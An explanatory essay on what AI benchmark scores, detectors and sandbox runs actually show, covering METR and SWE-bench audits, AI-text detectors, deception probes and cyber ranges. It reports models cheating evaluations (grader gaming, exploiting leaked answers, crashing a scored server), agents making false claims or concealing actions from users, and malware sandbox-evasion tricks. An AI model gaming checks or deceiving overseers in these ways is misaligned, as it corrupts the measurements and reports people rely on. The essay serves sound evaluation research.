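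| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long the tasks are that the model completes within the rules |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The same, if the model would do equally well on the runs where it cheated |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long the tasks are that the model gets the scorer to accept |

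All three figures come from the same model on the same tasks. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that figure's interval is so wide. The published intervals also understate the uncertainty, because each is calculated under only one way of treating the cheating runs. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the curve crosses 50% where there are few tasks, so a handful of results can move the crossing a long way. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

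The evaluation still supports some conclusions. The model may have been able to do a task honestly even though it cheated, so counting cheating runs as failures pushes the estimate down. If METR caught nearly all the cheating, 11.3 hours is more likely to be too low than too high. Undetected cheating would push the estimate up. METR also drew on other evidence, including further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend across models. It judged from this evidence that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. A non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

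The scoring method affects the horizon even when nobody cheats. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it scored their output as a whole instead of by automatic checks. A horizon measured with automatic checks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a professional's working day a model could take over.

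### When a score is wrong about its own benchmark

The examples so far concern correct scores that people might read too much into. A score can also give a wrong answer to the question the test was built to answer. Hamin and Edelman, who work on AI evaluation at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define evaluation cheating as a model's exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into *solution contamination*, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise, and *grader gaming*, in which the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by disabling a check in the code that would have failed.

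The definition does not specify whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. NIST's *Background* explains that this is because the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. If a pupil finds the answer sheet and reads it, even innocently, the mark is weak evidence of how well the pupil knows algebra. Comparisons between pupils also become less reliable, because those who ignored the sheet come out worse.

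Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's old test logs for cheating that had produced a successful result. They found it in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, they found solution contamination in 0.1% and grader gaming in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular known weakness in a server. Models there crashed the server by flooding it with traffic, and the scorer counted the crash as a success. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* acknowledges that the search could miss cases, so all of these rates are lower bounds. The logs come from models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't carry over to a model like Sol.

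Occasional cheating by models is not a reason to dismiss every agent benchmark, because at rates of a few tenths of a per cent it barely changes a score. The rate is not always this low, but evaluators can estimate it by including tasks that no honest method can solve. NIST describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Any pass on such a task must come from cheating, so the pass rate measures cheating directly. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The pass rate also gives the evaluator a figure that the likelihood ratio requires, which is how often a model passes without the ability.

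#### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified also had faults unrelated to cheating. It contains 500 problems from public Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a bug description and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI investigated the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

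The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one case the tests called a new function named `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function another name would fail. A further 18.8% had tests for features the description omitted, including one problem whose tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

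OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it examined, or 59.4%. Several accounts of the audit could leave the impression that this rate applies to all 500 problems in the benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 because models failed them, so faults are probably much rarer among the other 362. At least 82 of the 500, or about 16%, are faulty. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect engineer would score about 84%, barely above the best model's score.

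Some models had apparently seen the problems or their solutions in training. The problems come from public projects, whose code AI developers commonly train on. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and placed it in about the right release of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI concluded that further gains reflected exposure to the problems more than skill, and stopped reporting the score.

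OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but after auditing that one too, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Investigator programs under human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Strict tests again rejected good repairs, and tests with gaps let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named such gaps as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the programs did so in 4.1%.

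The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model failed only about 20%, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be sound, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but the score doesn't show which ones.

Despite the faults the audit found, there is good evidence that models improved a great deal. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, those tasks could explain only about 30 points, so at least 27 points came from tasks that the audit did not fault. Some of that gain may come from memorization, though OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it than on the older benchmark. The audit does make the 80.3% unusable as a measure of how many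 such repairs a model can make. OpenAI develops some of the models concerned and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but it published examples of the faults in SWE-bench Verified that other engineers can check.

### Knowing the answer and helping a novice

A benchmark without such faults can still measure something other than what a decision-maker needs to know. For example, governments and AI companies want to know whether language models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Leading models do better than experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But two well-known tests of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, score a model's answers to expert-written questions and involve no novices or laboratory work.

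Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

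The primary endpoint, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI access did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

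So few people finished that the trial had low *power*, which is the probability that a test detects an effect when there is one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval they obtained, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to find. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

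Other results suggested a modest benefit. On growing cells, the task with the most successes, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference slightly too small to be statistically significant. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI access would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The primary endpoint happens to have the same upper limit, but for a different quantity. Because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the data, it justifies another trial more than it justifies a firm conclusion.

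The trial thus doesn't show that AI gave novices no help, but it does provide useful evidence against the fear that access to a mid-2025 model was enough for most novices to complete this work. Only four of 77 people with unfiltered access to the best models of the day finished the core tasks in eight weeks. Even if AI access multiplied the internet group's completion rate by 2.62, only about 17% would finish.

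The trial and the knowledge tests don't contradict each other. A knowledge test measures whether a model can correctly answer questions framed by an expert, while the trial measured whether novices with a model complete more laboratory work than novices with the internet alone. To turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work, a novice has to ask the right question, recognize a wrong answer and carry out a correct one by hand. Participants struggled with all three. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

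The trial was run under narrow conditions. The organizers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also gave participants only four hours of training in using AI, and practised users might get more out of it. Most important, the models date from mid-2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Applying it to a current model would require evidence that the obstacles novices met in 2025 remain, and higher scores on the knowledge tests do little to show whether they do. A smaller study could provide some evidence, for example by checking whether newer models still give novices wrong sequences.

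### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

The field has made a decade of real progress by following benchmarks, despite their faults. An experiment from 2019 helps explain why. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet and ran existing image classifiers on them. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order.

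A drop of that size matters for some decisions and not for others. Suppose two classifiers score 76% and 70% on the old photographs, and 64% and 57% on the new ones. A researcher choosing which design to develop would pick the same one on either test. A hospital that needs at least 70% accuracy would approve the better classifier based on the old test and reject it based on the new one.

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, distinguishes two uses of benchmarks. A benchmark can guide progress, which requires it to rank models correctly. It can also certify that a system is ready for use, which requires the level of the score to mean something. In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar distinction between formative evaluation, which helps to improve a programme during development, and summative evaluation, which judges at the end whether it works. Koyejo thinks that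 defenders and critics of benchmarks talk past each other because the defenders are thinking of guidance and the critics are thinking of certification. He doesn't think the distinction settles every dispute, since people sometimes use "benchmark" to mean entirely different things.

The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A research team that follows a misleading score wastes some months of its own work, but if a company releases a system because it passed a misleading test, the mistake harms users who had no say in the testing. A company can reduce that risk with a small trial before a full release, but a regulator often has to decide on public evidence alone. It is therefore uncomfortable that lawmakers have started to rely on benchmarks. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's AI Act uses them to help decide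 which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and to help show that high-risk systems are accurate enough. Both tasks depend on the level of a score, which proved unreliable on ImageNet.

The order of models isn't safe either. Recht's experiment changed one thing, the photographs, and the new ones came from much the same kind of source. Koyejo lists several pressures that the experiment did not test:

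- Developers train their models to different degrees on tasks like those in the benchmark. This breaks no rule, but a model with more of such practice can overtake a better one.
- Once the leading models all score near the maximum, the differences between them are mostly noise. By one count that Koyejo cites, close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.
- Models that cheat more often rise above models that solve the tasks as intended.
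- Faulty tasks can reshuffle the order, as when a hidden test rewards whichever model happens to remember a function's name.

All of these matter most for small gaps between leading models, which are also the gaps that announcements tend to advertise. When models' scores are far apart, their ranking is less likely to change, and anyone can check whether it holds on new questions or on a second benchmark with a different scoring rule.

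An approximate order is enough for many buyers to start with. The company that tried one model on 50 of its own past bugs could do the same with the five highest-ranked models on a public benchmark. This trial would take a few days of computing, and it may well correct the order if the benchmark ranked two of the five wrongly. It wouldn't show whether the benchmark had left the best model out of the top five, but the company would still know how well its chosen model did on its own bugs.

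## What do a detector's alarm and its silence tell you?

Most current detectors get their scoring rule from examples. The developer of an AI-text detector, for instance, collects writing by people and by language models, and trains a program to tell them apart. The design question is whether a new text resembles the machine-written examples closely enough to score above the threshold. But a teacher who checks an essay with the detector wants to know who wrote the essay and, usually, whether the student cheated.

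### What share of the flags are right?

How much an alarm means depends partly on how common the target is. Suppose a college receives 10,000 essays and language models wrote 2% of them. This 2% is the *base rate*. The detector's *sensitivity*, the share of machine-written essays it flags, is 90%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of human essays it flags, is 1%.

The detector flags 180 of the 200 machine-written essays and 98 of the 9,800 human ones. That makes 278 flags, of which 180 are right, or 65%. It is tempting to think that a false-positive rate of 1% makes 99% of the flags right. But the 1% is a share of the human essays, and there are 49 times as many of those as machine-written ones. With b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

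share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table varies the false-positive rate and the base rate, and keeps the sensitivity at 90%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Flags that are right | Machine-written essays among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 180 of 278 (65%) | 20 of 9,722 (0.2%) |
| 2% | 5% | 180 of 670 (27%) | 20 of 9,330 (0.2%) |
| 25% | 1% | 2,250 of 2,325 (97%) | 250 of 7,675 (3.3%) |

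A flag that is right 65% of the time is a good reason to talk to the student about the essay, but a poor reason to punish them, because 98 honest students were also flagged. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 95% of flags to be right at a base rate of 2%.

When the detector stays silent, the chance that a machine wrote the essay falls from 2% to 0.2%. Most of the teacher's confidence in an unflagged essay comes from the base rate, though, because humans wrote 98% of the essays. A flag becomes much weaker evidence if the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, because its likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of machine writing, falls from 90 to 18. Silence divides those odds by about 10 at either rate.

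The 2% is only an assumption, and real rates can be much higher. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied applications to an American master's programme that forbids AI writing. In the 2025 cycle, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged at least one of the five essays for 56% of applicants. At base rates like that, a flag is much more likely to be right, and silence is less reassuring.

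A detector too weak to justify an accusation can still inform a college's policy. If the college knows the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, it can estimate what share of essays are machine-written without judging any individual essay. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of essays flagged, then divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the first row of the table, that is (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2%.

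### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

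Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of machine-written essays at the same false-positive rate. Suppose that on detector A, 90% of the machine-written essays score above every human essay and the other 10% score below them all. On detector B, every machine-written essay scores above 90% of the human essays and below the remaining 10%. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. If the college sets the threshold to flag no human essays, detector A catches 90% of the machine-written ones. Detector B catches none until the college accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, and then it catches them all.

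Something similar happens with real detectors. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, then looked for false claims in the agents' reports to the user. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 runs with false claims at a false-positive rate of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

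Even those rates need careful reading, because Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn and detections per run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% false-positive rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest runs of 16 turns, the average length in their study. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a user who reviews whole runs should still expect false alarms in more than 5% of honest ones.

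AUROC also leaves out the base rate, because it compares one positive case with one negative case no matter how rare positives are. It is useful for choosing between detectors during development, but deciding what to do about a flag requires the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and an estimate of the base rate.

### AI-text detectors since 2023

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors dates from the months after ChatGPT appeared. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors made almost no mistakes on the 88 American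 essays, but their average false-positive rate on the 91 TOEFL essays was 61%. If every student at the imagined college wrote like the TOEFL candidates, only about 3% of the flags would be right, barely above the base rate of 2%.

Consulting several detectors would not have protected these writers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had unusually low perplexity, which means a language model could predict their words easily. People with a small English vocabulary tend to write predictable sentences, and so do language models. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though the essays were now partly machine-written.

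False-positive rates have since fallen considerably, at least for the leading commercial products. Isley and colleagues had three years of applications from before ChatGPT, and GPTZero flagged virtually none. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. These applicants probably wrote better English than many TOEFL candidates, so the result does not show that GPTZero would not flag the 91 essays from 2023. It is still strong evidence, because it comes from thousands of real essays, and a detector company is unlikely to have trained on private admissions files.

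Other tests also found few false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran a detector called Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives from either Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. But zero false positives in 200 texts is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%, and at that rate only 55% of the college's flags would be right. The larger test is therefore much more informative.

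### Why silence is harder to interpret

Nakajima and Mizuno also measured how often Pangram misses AI-written text. They had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts by reducing each one to its key points and expanding those into a new abstract. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

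Suppose these rates held for the college's essays, with a false-positive rate of 0.02%. If GPT-5 had written the 200 machine-written essays, about 187 of 189 flags would be correct and the detector would miss 13 essays. If Muse-Glimmer had written them, about 40 of 42 flags would be correct and the detector would miss 160. A flag is strong evidence of machine writing in both cases. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of machine writing from 2% to 0.1% in the first case but only to 1.6% in the second, and the college doesn't know which model its students use.

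The uncertainty also affects estimates of how common machine writing is. If Pangram flagged 10% of a set of abstracts, the true share could be about 11% or nearly 50%, depending on which of these two models the writers had used.

Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to find out why the misses vary. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, while one trained only on earlier Meta models caught 3.8%. For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor from the same company, detectors trained only on the predecessors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. They missed far more from the other two, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, whose vocabulary had changed most from their companies' earlier models. Detectors can also miss rewrites by older models. Those trained on any of OpenAI's three newest models caught at most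 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4.

Adding more examples helped only to a limited extent. The researchers ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models kept false positives near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

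The study covers short abstracts from one journal and one version of Pangram, which the company retired on 30 September 2026. Its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but only a test would show that. A second detector may catch some of what the first one misses. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (a 2025 study of news articles) compares Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero labelled as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged, but flagged only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had cleared. Nobody knew whether AI had written the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

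Writers can also try to avoid a flag by "humanizing" a machine-written text, which means rewriting it so that it reads less like a machine's. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's high scores for machine-written academic texts largely disappeared after humanization. But in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), Pangram still labelled 92.8% of humanized machine-written reviews of scientific papers as AI or mixed. The effect seems to depend on the text and on the method of rewriting, so a college can't assume that silence means the same for a student who tried to hide AI use as for one who didn't.

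### Machine wording within the rules

Even a correct flag may not show that anyone did something wrong. Many conferences and journals let reviewers use a language model to improve the grammar and flow of a review, as long as the judgements are their own. Saha and colleagues built a test around this rule by taking reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people had certainly written, and having language models polish some of them and write other reviews from scratch.

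| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model from the paper and general guidelines | 98.3% identified | 95.8% identified |
| Written by a person, then polished by a model | 3.1% labelled "AI" | 3.4% labelled "AI" |
| Written by a person without AI | None labelled "AI" | 1% labelled "AI" |

Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, which they could have given the polished reviews. The figures for purely human reviews may be too favourable, because those reviews are public and the companies may have trained on them.

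The chance that a flagged reviewer broke the rule therefore depends on how many honest reviewers use AI for polishing. If a model wrote 2% of 10,000 reviews from scratch and none of the other reviewers used AI, Pangram would flag about 197 reviews and, going by the table, every flag would be right. If all the other reviewers had a model polish their reviews, Pangram would also flag about 304 permitted ones, and only 39% of the flags would be right.

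The same numbers limit how many alarms polishing can explain. Pangram's developer claimed that models had generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Saha and colleagues warn that this figure probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. But if every reviewer had used a model only to polish their review, an error rate of 3.1% would account for about 3 of those 21 percentage points. The rest would need another explanation, such as reviewers giving a model a few points and having it write the prose.

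Longer documents offer some protection against this error. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen papers submitted to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them (18.4%). It relied on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged and on authors' declarations about AI use. Saha and colleagues point out that if errors on different passages were independent, a paper that AI had only polished would be very unlikely to have more than half its passages flagged. But the errors may not be independent, because a writing style that triggers the detector in one passage may trigger it throughout the paper. Saha and colleagues studied short reviews, so they couldn't measure how often that happens.

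### From a trace to an offence

In 1998 Roger Cook and colleagues in the British forensic service proposed a *hierarchy of propositions* to help scientists decide which question their evidence could address. The University of Dundee's *4.7 Hierarchy of propositions* lists four levels, from the crime down to the trace: offence, activity, source and sub-source. Sub-source claims arise mainly with DNA, when a scientist can say whose DNA is in a sample but not whether it came from blood or saliva. The table applies the other three levels to broken glass and to the essay.

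| Level | Broken glass | Essay | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The glass on the suspect's clothes came from the smashed window | A language model produced the wording | For the essay, a detector's flag and its error rates |
| Activity | The suspect smashed the window | The student had a model write the essay | Drafts, the file's editing history, how well the student can explain the argument |
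| Offence | The suspect committed burglary | The student broke the college's rules | The wording of the rule, what the teacher allowed, any exemption |

University of Dundee's *4.10 Source level propositions* notes that scientists often address the source level because a laboratory can compare the glass on the clothes with glass from the window. A court cares more about the levels above it. Someone who stood near the window when another person broke it may also have glass on their clothes. To get from source to activity, a scientist needs to know how much glass each explanation would leave on the clothes and how long it would stay there.

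A correct source-level finding can be weak evidence at the activity level, as a British murder case shows. In 2001 a jury convicted Barry George of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. The evidence included a single particle of firearm residue from his coat pocket. Forensic scientists later judged that they would have been about as likely to find such a particle whether or not he had fired the gun, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, discusses the case under activity-level propositions.

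In the essay example, 180 of the 278 flags were right about the source. Suppose 45 of those 180 essays came from students who wrote a full draft in another language and had a model translate it. That leaves 135 students who had a model write the essay for them. If 15 of these were doing an assignment that asked for a machine-written essay to criticize, 120 broke the rules. A flag is therefore right about the source 65% of the time, about the activity 49% and about the offence 43%. However accurate the detector is, it can't distinguish the 45 translated essays or the 15 assigned ones from the other 120, because all of them contain a model's wording.

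The gap between levels is narrower where the rule is strict. Applicants to the programme that Isley and colleagues studied had to sign a statement that they had used neither generative AI nor prohibited translation help, so machine wording came close to proving a breach.

A college can also look directly for evidence at the activity level. An editing history that shows a student revising sentences over several evenings is good evidence against a flag. A history in which the whole essay appears in a single paste supports the flag, though the student may have typed the essay in another program. A student who can't explain the essay's central argument gives the teacher reason for concern even if no detector flagged the essay.

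### Detecting deception inside a model

Some researchers are building detectors for lies told by language models. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results to get a score. Researchers fit the weights to responses labelled honest or deceptive, hoping the probe will recognize deception that the text alone doesn't reveal. Each probe scores one model's processing, so finding collusion among several agents is a separate problem.

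In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on prompts that told a model to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes on other scenarios, including one in which a simulated trading agent conceals insider trading from its manager. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites an AUROC of 0.999 from this work.

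Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, because changing a threshold doesn't change any scores. It affects the reliability of silence more than that of an alarm. At a base rate of 2%, the share of alarms that are right falls only from 66% to 60%, but the number of missed lies per 10,000 responses rises from 8 to 54.

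A harder problem concerns the labels. Researchers calculate sensitivity and false-positive rates by comparing flags with cases whose true status they know. For essays they can use texts from before ChatGPT, but nobody has an equally certain collection of deceptive responses. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why a response may look like strategic deception without being a clear example of it:

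- The model may respond by reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without any plan to do so, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing something equally simple.
- The model may be acting a part. One test casts it as a secret service agent who assures the president that a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction.
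- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may then count as honest.

Kumar's own data show that a probe can score well even when its labels are doubtful. Between 29% and 41% of his "deceptive" examples may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated the actual lies. It was apparently responding to the instruction, or perhaps to an intention the instruction produced, but we can't tell which from the data.

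von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such substitutes on purpose. In one test they asked a model for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, and then gave the probe a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that follows obedience instead of truth will prefer the wrong answer. They ran this test and two others on eight earlier probes, and each probe failed at least one. A new probe, which they trained on examples that separate truth from obedience, passed all three. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the training data and that researchers can fix it.

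Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hold a secret, such as a belief about the user's sex, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they still held the belief when they denied it. Two earlier detectors did no better than chance on these denials, and the group's new probe did only somewhat better. A language model that read the written reasoning did well, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weak detector may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

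The results improved sharply within months. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations. They avoided the question of intent by targeting statements the model believes to be false. Most of their examples contradict something earlier in the same conversation, which makes the labels easier to check. They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

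At a base rate of 2%, those rates would make 39% of the flags correct, which is enough to choose responses for closer inspection. Smith and colleagues' objection still applies to the broader claim. A knowing falsehood can be evidence of an attempt to mislead, but it doesn't establish one, just as machine wording doesn't establish that a model wrote the essay. A model can also mislead people with true statements. The agents in these tests pursued a hidden task because someone had told them to. We don't know whether a probe would flag a model that had come to deceive people for its own ends, and researchers have no confirmed examples of such models with which to measure how often it would miss them.

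## What does a run in a sandbox tell you?

A detector examines something that already exists, such as an essay or a model's reply. In a sandbox, an evaluator lets a program act and records what it does. People then use the record to answer three questions:

- What did the program do here?
- What would it do outside?
- Can this environment hold it?

A good record of a sandbox run leaves little doubt about what the program did there. To predict what it would do outside the sandbox, an evaluator also needs evidence that the two settings don't differ in any important way. If the program never tried to escape, the fact that it stayed inside is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

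### What a clean malware verdict covers

Security companies have long used sandboxes to examine suspicious files. An email service may open an attachment on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and watch it for five minutes for any action on a list, such as encrypting documents, copying passwords or contacting a server that criminals are known to use. If the service reports the file as clean, it means that the service saw no listed action in that configuration during those five minutes.

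Malware authors exploit each of these limits. A program may wait an hour before acting, run only on computers with a certain language setting, or do nothing if it finds signs of a virtual machine. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, which largely halted the outbreak. He suspected that the worm's authors had added this check to detect sandboxes, some of which answer requests to any web address.

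A clean verdict is still useful. If 1 in 100 attachments is malicious and 90% of those misbehave within five minutes, a clean verdict lowers the risk to about 1 in 1,000. That is good enough for most people opening an invoice. A company that expects a skilled attacker to target it should rely on the verdict less, because the malicious files that get through may include some designed with a sandbox in mind. Extending the run to ten minutes would catch a program that waits six minutes before acting, but not one that waits until next month.

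### A simulated attack on a company network

Evaluators of AI models mostly use sandboxes to find out what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

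In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI had given the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

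Three genuine successes in 10 runs show that the model can complete the range, and one would have been enough. They give only an imprecise estimate of how often it would succeed, because 3 out of 10 is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. On its own, the difference between the two Mythos Preview versions is weak evidence of improvement, because if they were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before.

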